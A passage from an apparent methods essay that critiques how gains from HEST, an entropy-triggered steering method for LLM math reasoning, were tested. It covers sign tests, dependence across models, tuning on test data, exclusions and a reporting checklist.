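HEST can work by correcting a specific mistake. In one problem, the diagram shows a triangle with its right angle at S, but the unmodified model wrote that the right angle was at T and got the wrong answer. An edit at that token led it to write the correct angle, and it eventually gave the right answer, although it swapped the names of two sides along the way. In most of the other problems that HEST fixed, the first token to change was only a choice of wording. The model then continued differently and happened to finish correctly, which makes it harder to say why the edit helped.

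### Testing 88 against 63

The sign test asks how surprising the split between fixed and broken answers would be if each change were equally likely to go either way. With $n_f$ fixed answers and $n_b$ broken ones, where $n_f$ is the larger, and $n = n_f + n_b$, the two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=n_f}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,2^{-n}$$

The test ignores problems that both versions got right or both got wrong, which makes it more sensitive than comparing two separate accuracies. HEST's gain on MATH-500 with the smallest model is 1.8 points. If the two scores came from different sets of 500 problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.7 points. Because they come from the same 500 problems and only 23 outcomes changed, it is about 1.0 point. Even so, with 16 problems fixed and 7 broken, the test gives p = 0.09.

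Zhang and colleagues pooled the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500 and GSM8K. HEST fixed 88 answers and broke 63 (p = 0.050).

This figure overstates the evidence because the test treats all 151 changes as independent, while the three models solved the same problems. If one model's answer to a problem is easily fixed or broken, another model's answer may be easily changed in the same way. In an extreme case, every change would occur in two models, leaving about 44 fixed and 32 broken problems and a p-value of about 0.2. Ren and Ahn show how many false positives an independence assumption can produce. They split their agent's users at random into two halves 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven metrics. A test that treated each turn of conversation as independent found at least one difference in 98% of the splits, although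 no real difference existed. A test that grouped the turns by user, with recalibrated thresholds, did so in 4.5%. Researchers who test several models on one benchmark can similarly group the results by problem.

Zhang and colleagues chose the step length by the smallest model's accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K, so two of the six results come from the data used to choose it. They kept this step length for the other models and set those models' thresholds from the models' entropies on the test questions, without using the answers. They also ran the smallest model on 575 problems from OlympiadBench, a harder benchmark whose answers they did not use to choose settings, but left these results out of the pooled test. The table shows how the p-value changes when the OlympiadBench results are included.

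| Results | Fixed | Broken | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 88 | 63 | 0.05 |
| Smallest model, used to choose the step length | 39 | 23 | 0.06 |
| The two larger models | 49 | 40 | 0.40 |
| The two larger models and OlympiadBench | 64 | 63 | 1.00 |

Excluding the results used for tuning, HEST fixed and broke almost the same number of answers. Even the larger models' results aren't completely separate from the tuning, because the smallest model's scores on the same problems influenced the choice of step length. OlympiadBench may also be unusually hard for HEST, which intervened about 20 times per solution there, compared with nine on MATH-500, and each intervention could spoil a correct derivation.

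A fairer estimate for the smallest model is the average gain over all four step lengths that Zhang and colleagues tried, which is 1.1 points on MATH-500 and 0.2 on GSM8K. Confirming an effect this small would take roughly 10,000 problems. If the true share of changes that are improvements is 58%, as in the pooled results, a sign test needs about 280 changed answers to have an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05, and HEST changed the outcome in only about 2.8% of attempts.

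### What to report

Excluding cases can change a result as much as any of these choices, especially when the method affects which cases are excluded. Steering sometimes makes a model repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. With CAA, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did this on 131 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and scored 38.2% overall. If none of those 131 answers counted as right, excluding them would raise the score to 51.8%, above the unmodified model's 50.8% on all 500.

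In such cases, HEST falls back on the unmodified model's answer, which happened 78 times on the same model and benchmark. The unmodified model had also reached the limit on some problems, including four of the 17 that HEST fixed. Excluding those four, HEST fixed 13 and broke 11.

Zhu and Chang recommend publishing the number of cases planned, admitted and scored, along with the rule that connects them. In their simulation, 55 of 72 combinations of component and demand level had enough data for a comparison, and 54 remained at the end. They list the other 18 as abstentions, since scoring them would have treated missing evidence as a result. Ren and Ahn removed 16.1% of their agent's turns because they came from a test account or from clicks on suggested prompts. The agent almost always finished long reports requested through those clicks, so keeping those turns would have made it look more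 reliable than it was for real users.

A paper on an uncertainty trigger should therefore report:

- the model, the decoding settings and how the program computed entropy;
- the outcome measure, and whether the same classifier, judge or data also helped to build or tune the method;
- results for no intervention, a random trigger at the same rate, every token and a reversed intervention, with the computation each one used;
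- the intervention rate in the test itself, both for a typical text and over all tokens (with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, HEST steered 1.0% of tokens in the median solution but 14.8% overall, because a few solutions repeated themselves);
- the fixed and broken counts, including those between the method and its closest control, and a paired test that groups repeated uses of the same problem;
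- every setting tried, and the data used to choose among them;
- the number of cases planned, dropped and scored, the reason for each exclusion, and how often the program fell back on an ordinary answer.
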